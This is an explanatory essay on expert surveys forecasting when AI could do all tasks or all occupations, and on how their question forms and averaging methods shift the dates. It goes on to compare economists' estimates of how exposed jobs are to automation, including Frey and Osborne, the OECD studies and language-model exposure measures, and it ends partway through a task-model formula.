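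The most popular category is the respondents' own. One possible reason is that AI researchers know the hard parts of their work in detail and may see a surgeon's or a plumber's work as simpler than it is. They may also reason that machines that can do AI research will soon learn to do everything else, which would make AI research one of the last human jobs almost by definition. Or the questionnaire may have prompted the answer, since "AI researcher" was the last of the four occupations they had just considered. Asking surgeons and truck drivers the same question would help to separate the first reason from the others.

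If AI research is among the last work to be automated because automating it would lead to automating the rest, though, its date should be close to the date for HLMI. A forecaster who holds that view can put both in 2047 or both in 2116, but has no reason to put them decades apart.

### Testing the explanations

Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption only when answering the question about tasks (HLMI). Those who expected disasters could therefore allow for them in their FAOL forecasts but not in their HLMI forecasts, which would make the FAOL dates later. The 2016 medians allow a rough check on how much later.

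Suppose this difference were the whole explanation, and that FAOL would arrive as soon as HLMI did. The probability of FAOL by a given year would then be at least the probability that science continues undisrupted until that year, multiplied by the probability of HLMI by that year if it does. Respondents gave FAOL a 10% chance within 50 years and HLMI at least a 50% chance, so they would have had to put the chance of science continuing undisrupted for those 50 years at no more than 20% (10% divided by 50%). The fixed-years answers, 0.01% for FAOL and 10% for HLMI within 20 years, would imply at most a 0.1% chance of 20 undisrupted years.

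These medians come from different groups, so the calculation does not describe any one person's beliefs. Still, AI researchers in 2016 were very probably not 80% sure of a disaster for science within 50 years, let alone 99.9% sure of one within 20. Respondents in the occupation branch also gave surgeons a 90% chance of becoming automatable within 50 years, which is hard to reconcile with such pessimism. The condition probably explains some of the gap but not most of it.

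The earlier questions about specific occupations may help explain the gap. AI Impacts wrote after the first round that asking people about specific jobs "massively changes" their forecasts. A respondent in a hurry who is asked about "every task" may picture a typical difficult task and give a date for that, although HLMI arrives only when machines can do the hardest one. The occupation branch made people look for the hardest case before they gave a date for all occupations. Their earlier answers may also have pushed that date later, since someone who has written 10 years for truck drivers and 50 for AI researchers may feel that "all occupations" calls for a much bigger number.

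In the January 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without human input within 27 years. They gave HLMI, which covers every task, an even chance within 24 years. These forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because machines could be better than mathematicians at such problems and still not solve one. But they fit the idea that people underestimate what "every task" includes and give later dates when they are asked about a specific hard case.

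The forecast dates for FAOL and the last occupation closely match, which also fits this explanation but does not prove it. Respondents who reasoned correctly would give matching dates whatever their reason for expecting the last occupation to be automated late. AI Impacts' evidence does not establish its claim that the job questions change the forecasts, because the branches differed in other ways and everyone who forecast FAOL had answered the job questions first.

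The preprint also suggests, based on the organisers' experience of testing the questions, that some people took FAOL to require employers to use the machines. The name encourages this reading, because "full automation of labour" sounds like something that happens to an economy. The question wording does too: the fixed-years question asked how likely it was that FAOL "will happen", whereas the HLMI question asked whether HLMI "exists".

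The survey's instructions discouraged respondents from forecasting adoption instead of feasibility. Those in the occupation branch read "Think feasibility, not adoption" at the start and a second reminder when they chose the last occupation, while those in the task branch read it once. The answers do not look like adoption forecasts either. AI laboratories would presumably be among the first employers to use an automated AI researcher, yet AI research has the latest date of the four named occupations. And if the name "full automation of labor" (FAOL) had made people add decades for adoption, the median date for FAOL should be well after that for the last occupation, but in 2016 it was ten years earlier.

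According to the preprint, respondents may also have thought of physical manipulation when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". In that case, the HLMI date would be a date for mental work only. But respondents expected truck drivers and surgeons to become automatable before AI researchers, and in 2023 they expected a machine that can install the electrical wiring in a new house to be 17 years away, seven years sooner than HLMI. Adding physical work to a forecast for mental work should therefore have changed it little. The journal version leaves out both this explanation and the one about adoption.

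Respondents may have believed that occupations demand more than tasks do, as in the paralegal example, and the 2023 answers offer some support for this. Researchers gave 19 years for AI that can carry out a machine learning study and write it up well enough for a leading conference. That is a large part of an AI researcher's work, yet they expected AI researchers to be automated after surgeons, and surgeons after the mathematics problem, which they gave 27 years. The comparison is not exact, because a task counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could build the system within a year, even if the system was no cheaper than a person. Still, respondents may have thought the other parts of a researcher's job were much harder, such as choosing the questions, supervising students and deciding when to abandon a project.

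Respondents also reported how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance at the tasks it studies, and how long that had taken. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level 19 years after 2023, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. The organisers warn that no particular share of areas has to reach human level before machines can do every task. Still, the estimate may be close to the HLMI date because people who read "every task" were thinking mostly of the kind of task that AI researchers study.

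The choice of unit alone probably doesn't produce the gap. Walsh asked AI experts about professions, and their 50% date, as listed in AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey*, is the same as the one ESPAI's 2016 respondents gave for all tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* describes the two questions as almost identical. But Walsh asked only about "most" professions, so his respondents could leave out the occupations that seem to make FAOL so late.

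Of these explanations, the effect of considering hard occupations one at a time fits the answers best, perhaps together with a wider reading of "occupation". The evidence is all indirect, because no published AI Impacts round changed one difference between the branches while keeping the others fixed.

### An experiment that would separate them

A future survey round could independently vary whether the question is about tasks or occupations, whether respondents must assume undisrupted science, and whether they first consider specific examples. In the task version, the examples would be four tasks plus one that the respondent expects to be automated last. If the 2,488 people who answered one of the two questions in 2023 were split evenly among the eight resulting groups, each group would have 311 people, more than the 202 whose answers produced the 2022 FAOL date.

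If the examples in the question about full automation of labour (FAOL) cause the gap, people who forecast FAOL without them should give a date close to the one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). People who name the hardest task they can think of just before forecasting HLMI should give a much later date for it. If the HLMI question's assumption about science matters, adding it to the FAOL question should make the FAOL date earlier. If tasks and occupations still got different dates under identical conditions, the difference would have to come from how people understand the two words.

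Follow-up questions could then show how respondents had understood the question. After giving a date, they could say whether they had included physical work and whether they had pictured machines that employers were already using. In 2016 the organisers invited a small random share of respondents to comment on how they had interpreted the questions. If that share was a tenth, as the printout's settings suggest, only about ten people in the occupation branch were invited.

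It would also help to ask some people both questions, in random order. Those who gave FAOL the later date could then read the argument that this is a contradiction, and either change an answer or defend the difference. If they defended it, that would show they had two events in mind. If they changed an answer, it would matter which one, because the 2023 results alone give no reason to prefer 2047 to 2116.

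## How the form of the answer and the averaging change the date

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The organisers fitted a curve to each person's pairs, averaged the curves, and took the dates 2047 and 2116 from the result. The published dates therefore depend on how the organisers asked for the pairs and combined them, as well as on how they defined the milestone.

### Two ways to ask for the same belief

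ESPAI's fixed-probabilities questions give respondents probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and ask for the number of years. Its fixed-years questions give them 10, 20 and 50 years (40 instead of 50 for HLMI) and ask for the probability. Someone with a settled view could answer either form, because "a 50% chance within 20 years" is the same belief whichever number the questionnaire supplies. ESPAI's organisers randomly assign each person to one form for the whole survey.

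In 2023 the combined forecast for HLMI reached 50% after 34 years (2057) among people who answered fixed-years questions, and after 17 years (2040) among those who answered fixed-probabilities questions. The published date of 2047 is a blend of the two. The 17-year difference between them is larger than the 13-year shift in the published date between 2022 and 2023.

The raw answers show the same effect before any curve fitting. The table gives the median answers from 2023, as listed in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis published by AI Impacts.

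| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

For HLMI, the median wait was 5 years in one form and 10 in the other for a 10% chance, and 20 years against 40 for a 50% chance. For FAOL, the median respondent put a 50% chance 70 years away in the fixed-probabilities form, but gave only a 10% chance within 50 years in the other. A very steep rise in probability between years 50 and 70 could reconcile these answers, but the fixed-probabilities answers had already reached 10% at 40 years. A straight line from there to 50% at 70 years gives 23% at 50 years, more than twice the other group's 10%.

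The effect also appears in answers about retail sales jobs. The median fixed-years respondent gave a 50% chance that these jobs would be automatable within 20 years. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of respondents expected the chance to reach 50% within that time.

Other surveys agree on the direction but not on the size. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, reports 46 years for HLMI from fixed-years questions and 29 from fixed-probabilities questions. A regression in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* implies that the fixed-probabilities form shortened individual forecasts by about 29% in 2016. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found a reduction of 57% in their 2019 survey. (Their questionnaire was more precise than the "almost every task" of their abstract: it asked about more than 90% of economically relevant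 tasks, done better than the median person paid to do them.)

Trends in the answers are more reliable than the dates themselves. Between 2022 and 2023 the expected wait for HLMI fell by 12 years in both forms, from 46 to 34 in one and from 29 to 17 in the other. Researchers became more optimistic about the speed of progress, even though their answers leave it unclear whether they expected HLMI around 2040 or around 2057.

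### Possible causes

Some fixed-years respondents may have misread the question. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of HLMI in the first ten years, 30% in the next ten and 40% in the twenty after that. The correct answers are 20%, 50% and 90%, because each period includes the earlier ones, but a hurried reader might write 20%, 30% and 40%. In 2023 the organisers caught some mistakes of this kind. They removed 555 answers in which the probability fell over time, which is impossible, and another 117 in which the probabilities added up to 100% and the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. Neither check would have removed an answer of 20%, 30% and 40%.

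Misreading can't be the whole explanation, because it has no effect on the answer for the first ten years, and the two groups already disagreed about that period. The median fixed-years respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance within ten years, while the other group's median answer reached 10% after five.

Another possibility is that the fixed-probabilities form makes doubt harder to express. Asking when FAOL will have a 90% chance implies that it eventually will, and a sceptic has to write "never" to disagree, which few did. The organisers coded "never" as 100 million years, and the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000 years, about what three such answers among some 390 people would produce. In the fixed-years form a sceptic only has to write 0%, and at least 15% of respondents did so even for the 50-year period. Many of them may have expected FAOL in, say, 200 years rather than never,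 so this comparison is only suggestive.

Overconfidence explains the difference less well. If people who name years made their range too narrow, their 10% date would be too late and their 90% date too early, but their 50% date would be roughly unchanged. But for HLMI, the 10% and 50% dates both came earlier.

### Which form is more accurate?

The organisers don't know which form of the answer is more accurate. They wrote in their first paper that the forecasting literature offers "no clear guidance" on this, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* repeats the point for the 2023 round. So they give both forms equal standing, which is sensible but doesn't make the average correct, because if only one form is biased, averaging keeps half the bias.

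In a study outside AI, *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008) found a "slight but consistent superiority" for fixing the value and asking for the probability, as a fixed-years question does. The answers were more accurate and contradicted each other less often, and most participants preferred the method. This is only a mild reason to favour the later dates, because the advantage was small and may not carry over from estimating quantities in an experiment to forecasting events decades away.

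ESPAI's early answers could provide a more direct test. In 2016 respondents also forecast 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a school essay, and the ten-year probabilities they gave were for 2026. Scoring both forms against what happened would show which was more accurate over that decade. But the milestones are not independent. If AI as a whole advanced faster than researchers expected, the form that produces earlier dates would score better on most of them, whether or not it is the better way to ask.

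The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* is more pessimistic. It concludes that if a seemingly unimportant change to a question moves the answers this much, even the average answer to any one version is probably not an accurate guide.

### From three pairs to a curve

To average people who answered different questions, the organisers need each person's probability for every year. They get it by fitting a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. The probability that the milestone arrives within t years is

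F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) θ^k) × ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx

The shape k controls how the curve rises, and the scale θ stretches it along the time axis. The constant Γ(k) makes the curve approach 100%. A computer tries different values of k and θ to find those that minimise the squared error, which is the sum of (p − F(t))² over the person's three pairs, where p is the probability in each pair.

The median fixed-years answers for FAOL were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. With k = 2, the gamma formula simplifies to F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ)e^(−t/θ), and θ = 94 years fits these answers closely, giving 0.5%, 2.0% and 10.0%. This curve reaches 50% after 158 years, in about 2181. But a person who gave those answers was not asked about any year after 2073, and might think that FAOL has a 60% chance of never happening. Zhang and colleagues point out that a gamma curve rules this out, because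 it always approaches 100%.

The problem is worse for people who answered 0% for all three periods. Any curve that stays close to zero until 2073 fits their answers almost perfectly, whether it reaches 50% in 2200 or in 5000. The answers therefore don't determine a date, and the date that enters the average depends on where the fitting program happens to stop.

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two of the three points from a respondent who answered fixed-probabilities questions, but usually not through all three. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, where the fitted curve gives 99.98%. That raises the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1.

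Squared error permits this because it treats a gap of ten percentage points the same everywhere. Moving someone from 90% to 99.98% costs about 0.01, and so does moving them from 50% to 60%, although the first change turns a likely event into a near certainty. Adamczewski prefers log loss, which for a stated probability p and a fitted probability q is

−[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

Moving from 90% to 99.98% adds about 0.53 to the log loss of a perfect fit, while moving from 50% to 60% adds about 0.02, so the first error counts about 26 times as much. A program that minimises log loss will therefore produce small errors at all three points to avoid a very large one at the end.

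Adamczewski informally estimates that squared error gives extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers. He also tried flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither change moved the combined forecast much, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable. The fitting matters for working out what an individual respondent believed, but the averaging has far more effect on the headline date.

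### The mean and the median of the curves

For each year, ESPAI's organisers take the mean of the respondents' probabilities, which is their sum divided by the number of people. They could instead take the median, which is the middle probability when all the answers are in order.

| By the year | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 40% | 10% | 0% | 17% | 10% |
| 2060 | 60% | 30% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
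| 2080 | 70% | 50% | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| 2100 | 80% | 70% | 0% | 50% | 70% |
| 2120 | 90% | 80% | 0% | 57% | 80% |
| 2200 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 68% | 100% |
| 2800 | 100% | 100% | 40% | 80% | 100% |

The median reaches 50% in 2080 and 80% in 2120, while the mean reaches 50% in 2100 and 80% in 2800. Ada's optimism raises the mean at first, and Cleo's scepticism holds it down later. If Cleo had said "never", the mean would stop at 67% and never reach 80%, but the median would be the same.

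It isn't obvious whether the median or the mean is better. The median protects the result from one eccentric answer, but it also ignores how confident people are. Ada could raise her probability for 2040 to 100% without changing the median. The mean counts every answer, so a minority of sceptics can push the later dates out by centuries.

Averaging years instead of probabilities lets the "never" answers inflate the mean, which was 508,000 years for a 10% chance of FAOL. Adamczewski chose the median because it gives the same curve whether it is applied to years or probabilities, but he rates his confidence that it improves on the mean as "very low".

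He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives extreme answers more influence. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, it gives 3.2%. Lowering the 1% forecast to 0.1% reduces that result to 1.0%, but reduces the ordinary mean only from 5.5% to 5.05%. However, a single answer of exactly 0% makes the result 0%, and many ESPAI respondents answered 0% or 100%.

Zhang and colleagues instead took the median of everyone's k and the median of everyone's θ and drew a single curve from those two numbers. They chose this method partly because earlier research had found it more accurate. In their data the 50% date hardly changed, but the curve was steeper, with less probability on very early and very late dates.

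### Adamczewski's pooled forecast

Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast, using the median and his flexible curves. The table compares this forecast with his rerun of the earlier method. The rerun gives a 50% date of 2110 for occupations, compared with 2116 in the published article.

| Forecast | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (HLMI), mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
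| Occupations (FAOL), mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The pooled 80% date is earlier than either separate date. Pooling alone cannot explain this, because averaging two curves gives a date between theirs. The new curves had little effect, so the switch from the mean to the median must be responsible. The most striking change in the table, from 2843 to 2103, therefore comes mainly from the choice Adamczewski is least confident in.

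The mean can take until 2843 to reach 80% even if a typical researcher doesn't expect to wait eight centuries. It would be 80%, for example, if a fifth of respondents were still at zero and everyone else was at 100%. Adamczewski's charts of the individual FAOL curves show something like this. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of the probabilities are very low and a few are high. By 2080 and 2100 there are two big clusters, one near zero and one near certainty. By 2500 most are close to 100%, but a substantial minority are still far lower. The HLMI curves never split so sharply.

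When respondents are sharply divided, the mean and median of their probabilities can be far apart. If 55% of respondents are sure that FAOL will be feasible by 2100 and 45% are sure that it won't, the mean is 55% and the median is 100%. The mean makes the group look uncertain even though every respondent is sure, and the median reflects only the majority's view. If a few people changed their minds, the median could fall from 100% to 0%.

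Some of the division may come from the questionnaire. The median fixed-probabilities respondent gave FAOL a 50% chance by 2093, while the gamma curve fitted to the median fixed-years answers gives it only about 20% by 2100. Two groups with identical beliefs could therefore have been on different sides after answering different forms. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided.

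He recommends showing the range of opinion with the forecast. In the pooled data, the middle half of respondents gave a chance between 1% and 60% by 2048, and between 25% and 100% by 2103. The shaded band around ESPAI's published curves is much narrower because it shows how precisely the sample measures the average. The band shrinks when more people take the survey, even if they disagree as much as before.

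At least a quarter of the pooled curves thus reach 100%, after rounding, by 2103. Commenters on *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told*, a forum post about the reanalysis, took this as a sign that the experts were overconfident. That is mostly unfair, because most of the certainty must come from extending the curves beyond the experts' answers. Nobody had to give a probability for 2103, and the fixed-probabilities form has no question about probabilities above 90%. Among those who could answer 100%, no more than about 15% gave HLMI a chance above 95% within 40 years.

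### The date that people quote

Readers rarely see these complications, and often see only one of the two milestones. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey's preprint. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

Seven articles are a small sample, but six of them give only the earlier date, so their readers would not learn that the same survey also produced a date 69 years later. The survey papers give both dates in their abstracts. The selection may not be deliberate, because the abstracts put HLMI first, more people answered that question, and its name sounds more like the "human-level AI" that many authors want a date for. Grace, one of the organisers, also led the first report on the 2022 round with the HLMI date and admitted that it "biasedly" left out the FAOL data.

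Adamczewski's main argument for pooling is that people will remember one number whatever the organisers do, so the organisers should supply one that uses all the answers. He would also prefer them to quote two points rather than a single median, for example that full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103.

The objection is that the two questions may be about different events. Suppose every researcher were certain that machines would become able to do all tasks in 2047 and all occupations in 2116. Averaging the two sets of curves would give a 50% chance from 2047 until 2116, even though nobody was uncertain. The apparent uncertainty would only reflect which question each person was asked. In the real data, 2073 may be too late for one milestone and too early for the other.

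Adamczewski replies that the organisers already combine fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also differ a great deal. But those two forms are logically equivalent, so they are about the same event. The questions about tasks and occupations may be about different events, and anyone who thinks they are should keep the curves separate.

Pooling the answers about tasks and occupations requires a choice of weights. Adamczewski weights the two equally, although more than twice as many people answered the question about tasks. Counting each person equally would give tasks 69% of the weight and presumably make the pooled dates earlier. He says that AI Impacts plans to use his code for future rounds of the survey. If it also adopts his settings, anyone comparing the new dates with those from 2023 would need to apply the same settings to the 2023 answers. Otherwise, they could mistake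 a change in method for a change in respondents' views.

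## How economists count automatable tasks and jobs

ESPAI and similar surveys ask when machines will be able to do a specified amount of work. Economists usually estimate how much of an occupation's current work a technology could do or speed up, often without naming a year. They call this estimate exposure, and it does not by itself predict job loss.

The two best-known estimates for the US put 47% and 9% of jobs at high risk of automation. Both depend on the same 70 judgements about what machines can do, so the gap between them does not reflect a disagreement about machines.

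### Seventy labels and a classifier

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, began with 702 US occupations from O\*NET. Together with a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 of the occupations by hand, choosing the ones they felt most confident about. They gave an occupation a 1 only if they thought the computer-controlled equipment of the time could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and otherwise a 0. They gave a 1 to 37 of the 70.

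A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, then extended the labels to the other 632 occupations. Its inputs were nine O\*NET ratings of things that Frey and Osborne considered hard to automate:

- Perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces.
- Creative intelligence: originality and knowledge of the fine arts.
- Social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others.

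The program combines an occupation's ratings into a score f and converts it into a probability that the occupation is automatable:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of 2 gives 88% and a score of −2 gives 12%. When Frey and Osborne trained the program on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half, it ranked an occupation labelled automatable above one labelled non-automatable about 89% of the time. So the labels follow a pattern in the nine ratings. The test can't show that the labels are correct, because it only compares the program's rankings with labels from the same people who labelled the training half.

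Finally, Frey and Osborne added up the employment in all occupations with a probability of at least 70%. These occupations had 47% of US jobs in 2010. Another 19% of jobs were in occupations between 30% and 70%, and 33% were in occupations below 30%. The 47% is a share of existing jobs, not of tasks. It includes every worker in an occupation at 71%, just as it does at 99%, but none in an occupation at 69%.

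The share of employees counted as at high risk depends heavily on the cut-off. Coelli and Borland (2019) found in *Behind the headline number*, a Melbourne Institute working paper, that a cut-off of 50% would have put 64% of employees at high risk, and a cut-off of 90% only 31%.

Frey and Osborne gave no date beyond "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and did not estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate. But they suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline. Because few occupations had middling probabilities, they expected two waves of automation with a plateau between them. Coelli and Borland think the shortage of middling probabilities more likely comes from the method, since the formula pushes probabilities towards 0% and 100% and the labels were split almost evenly.

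### Problems with the labels

Coelli and Borland's main objection is to the hand labels. Accountants and auditors were labelled 1, for automatable, although O\*NET's task list for them includes interviewing workers, inspecting cash on hand and advising management. Coelli and Borland also argued that AI would not take over the interpretation of accounts. That argument is less convincing now, but under a rule that requires machines to do every task, the interviews and cash inspections are enough reason to label accountants 0.

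The labelling question also excluded the work of collecting data, because the experts had to take "big data" as given. Thirteen of the occupations labelled automatable involve non-routine mental work, and O\*NET rates "getting information" as at least average in importance and difficulty for twelve of them.

The results don't fit Frey and Osborne's theory very well either. They regarded dexterity as an obstacle to automation, yet occupations that need more manual dexterity tended to get higher probabilities of automation. The classifier's results also sometimes contradicted the experts' labels. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions from Artificial Intelligence* points out that the experts labelled restaurant servers as not automatable, but the model gave them a 94% chance. Surveyors, whom the experts had labelled automatable, got 38%. Frey and Osborne expected the classifier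 to correct some mistaken labels, but their method doesn't show whether the label or the correction is right.

Coelli and Borland then compared the probabilities with US employment growth from 2013 to 2018. Employment grew by about 7.4% in the high-risk occupations and 10.9% in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The full set of probabilities predicted growth better, with an increase from 0% to 100% associated with 6.6 percentage points less growth. But after Coelli and Borland controlled for whether an occupation's work was routine and whether it was manual or mental, the difference shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The number of personal care aides, who were rated high-risk, rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million.

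Five years is a short period over which to test a forecast for "a decade or two", and Frey and Osborne were not forecasting employment. Coelli and Borland allowed for this by asking only whether the probabilities helped to explain which occupations grew faster. The probabilities explained little beyond what a much older and simpler classification of jobs already explained. This is a good reason not to use them to predict employment, but it doesn't show which occupations machines could have taken over.

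### How 47% became 9%

An occupation-based estimate treats all bookkeepers as doing the same work. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, used workers' own reports of what they do, in four steps:

1. They took US workers from the Survey of Adult Skills, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs in many countries. It asks people about their tasks, such as selling, influencing others or working with their hands.
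2. They gave each worker Frey and Osborne's probabilities. The survey data identified only broad groups of occupations, so a worker could have several candidate probabilities.
3. They fitted a regression that predicts the probability from the worker's tasks, along with education, income, firm size and other characteristics. They repeated this, each time giving more weight to the candidates that fitted a worker's answers best.
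4. They used the regression to predict a new probability for each worker, and counted the workers at 70% or more.

Only 9% of US workers were above the cut-off. The average for the 21 countries in the study was also 9%, ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. The regression redistributed Frey and Osborne's probabilities among workers, without any new judgement about what machines can do.

Arntz and colleagues attribute the drop to the variety of work within occupations. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks a 98% probability of automation, but only 24% of these clerks do their job with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople were given a 92% probability, but only 4% of them do their job with neither. Group work and face-to-face contact lower a worker's predicted probability, so most of these clerks and salespeople fall below 70%.

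Coelli and Borland dispute this in a footnote. They attribute most of the drop to the survey's 39 broad occupation groups, which hide differences between occupations. Suppose one group contains two equally large occupations with automation probabilities of 98% and 40%, and workers in both report similar tasks. Frey and Osborne would count half of these workers as high-risk. A regression that doesn't distinguish the two occupations would predict about 69% for everyone and count nobody as high-risk. Averaging would remove the high-risk jobs from the count even if every worker within each occupation did identical work.

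In a later paper, *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage report that the US figure falls from 38% to 9% when only task variety changes. This suggests that the drop from 47% to 38% has some other source. It doesn't rule out Coelli and Borland's explanation for the rest of the drop, because the 9% figure still comes from a regression. A follow-up for the OECD by Nedelkoska and Quintini used finer occupation groups and found more jobs at high risk, 14% across 32 countries according to BCBC's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018). Finer groups would have this effect if averaging had hidden some high-risk jobs, although the set of countries also changed.

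So both explanations are probably partly right, and 9% is not simply a corrected version of 47%. It also doesn't mean that machines can do only 9% of the work, because many workers moved from the extremes of the scale to the middle, where a machine might do much of their job but not all of it.

Osborne later switched to tasks. In *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, Duckworth, Graham and Osborne asked 156 experts to rate individual tasks from 1 ("not automatable today") to 4 ("completely automatable today"). A 3 meant that machines could do most of the task but still needed a human. When the researchers used the 4,599 responses to estimate ratings for other work activities, the average was 2.7. On this scale, a great deal of work is mostly automatable, but far less of it is completely automatable.

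### Ratings for language models

Large language models made most of these ratings obsolete, because the models are good at writing and analysis, which older measures tended to treat as safe from automation. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) had people and the language model GPT-4 rate O\*NET's tasks again. A task counts as exposed if a language model, alone or with software built around it, could cut the time it takes by at least half. The researchers estimated that around 80% of US workers could see at least 10% of their tasks affected, and 19% could see at least half affected.

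Halving the time a task takes is much less than automating it. If half of a paralegal's 40-hour week consists of exposed tasks and AI halves the time they take, the week's work still takes 30 hours. Even a worker whose tasks are all exposed would have 20 hours of work left. This worker counts towards the 19%, but under Frey and Osborne's rule the occupation would be automatable only if no hours were left.

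Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) adds a measure called "observed exposure", based on how people use the company's model, Claude. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as exposed and it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. It gets full weight if Claude does it automatically and half weight if Claude assists a person. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

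Computer and mathematical occupations score 94% on Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, but their observed exposure is only 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, while 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, are in occupations with a score of zero. Because of the half weights, a score of 33% could mean that Claude does a third of the work or that it helps with two thirds. Anthropic's chart labels the 94% as the share of tasks that language models could "perform", but the underlying rating requires only that they make the work faster.

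Observed use is better evidence that AI can do a task than an expert's guess, but a lack of observed use is only weak evidence that it can't. For instance, nobody in the data used Claude to authorise drug refills, though Anthropic considers that task feasible. People may also use another company's model. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that measures based on chat logs assign too many conversations to generic activities that occur in many occupations. They instead use a national survey that asks workers which tasks they use AI for.

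Neither approach to language models covers most physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) therefore also assesses what robots can do. It finds that robots or language models could do or speed up about 80% of job tasks, weighted by working time. The robots counted often work only in limited settings and cost far more than human labour.

| Figure | Percentage of what | What counts |
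|---|---|---|
| 47% (Frey and Osborne) | US jobs in 2010 | Occupation has at least a 70% probability of being fully automatable |
| 9% (Arntz and colleagues) | US workers in a survey | Worker's own job has a predicted probability of at least 70% |
| 80% (Eloundou and colleagues) | US workers | At least 10% of tasks affected |
| 19% (Eloundou and colleagues) | US workers | At least 50% of tasks affected |
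| 33% (Anthropic) | Tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, weighted by time and employment | Claude does the task (full weight) or assists with it (half weight) |
| 80% (Anthropic) | Job tasks in the US, weighted by working time | Exposed to robots or language models |

The measures also differ on which occupations are most exposed. In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.31 between a measure based on patents and one based on AI benchmarks, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Schaal's own index, based on a language model's ratings of tasks, has a correlation of 0.72 with Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, but no positive relationship with the indices that predate language models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found "remarkably little agreement" when it compared the main measures. It also criticises much of this research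 for not carefully distinguishing between AI doing a task, speeding it up and making it easier for less skilled people.

### Ninety tasks out of a hundred

Even perfect ratings of every task would not determine how many occupations are automated. Suppose an economy has ten occupations, each with 100 workers and ten tasks, and every task takes the same amount of time. Machines then take over 90 of the 100 tasks.

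| Measure | One human task left in each occupation | All ten human tasks left in one occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated | 90% | 90% |
| Occupations fully automated | 0% | 90% |
| Workers with at least half of their tasks automated | 100% | 90% |
| Workers needed if output stays the same | 10% | 10% |

If the ten remaining tasks are spread evenly, no occupation is fully automated, but if they all belong to one occupation, the other nine are. A measure that counts whole occupations, like Frey and Osborne's, therefore gives a much higher figure when the remaining tasks are concentrated. A measure that counts workers with at least half of their tasks affected, like Eloundou and colleagues' 19%, gives a slightly higher figure when they are spread evenly.

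Both cases leave enough human work for 100 of the original 1,000 people. With the even spread, every occupation keeps some human work, so each needs more workers if people buy more of what it produces. In the concentrated case, extra demand for the products of the nine automated occupations creates no human work in them.

### The task model

Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that relates output to the work and machines that go into it. In a basic task model, total output Y depends on the output y of each of n tasks:

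Y = [(y₁^ρ + y₂^ρ + … + yₙ^ρ) / n]^(1/ρ)

yᵢ = aᵢLᵢ + bᵢKᵢ

Here Lᵢ is the hours people spend on task i, and Kᵢ is the hours machines spend on it. The numbers aᵢ and bᵢ are how much of the task a person and a machine each get done in an hour. People and machines are interchangeable within a task, apart from their speed. The parameter ρ, which is below 1, determines how well doing more of one task makes up for doing less of another. When ρ is negative, the tasks are complements, which means that each one makes the others more useful, and output is zero if any task goes undone. When ρ is close to 1, a firm that neglects one task can make up for almost all of the loss by doing more of another.

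Frey and Osborne used a simpler version with two kinds of work:

Q = (L_S + C)^(1−β) × L_NS^β

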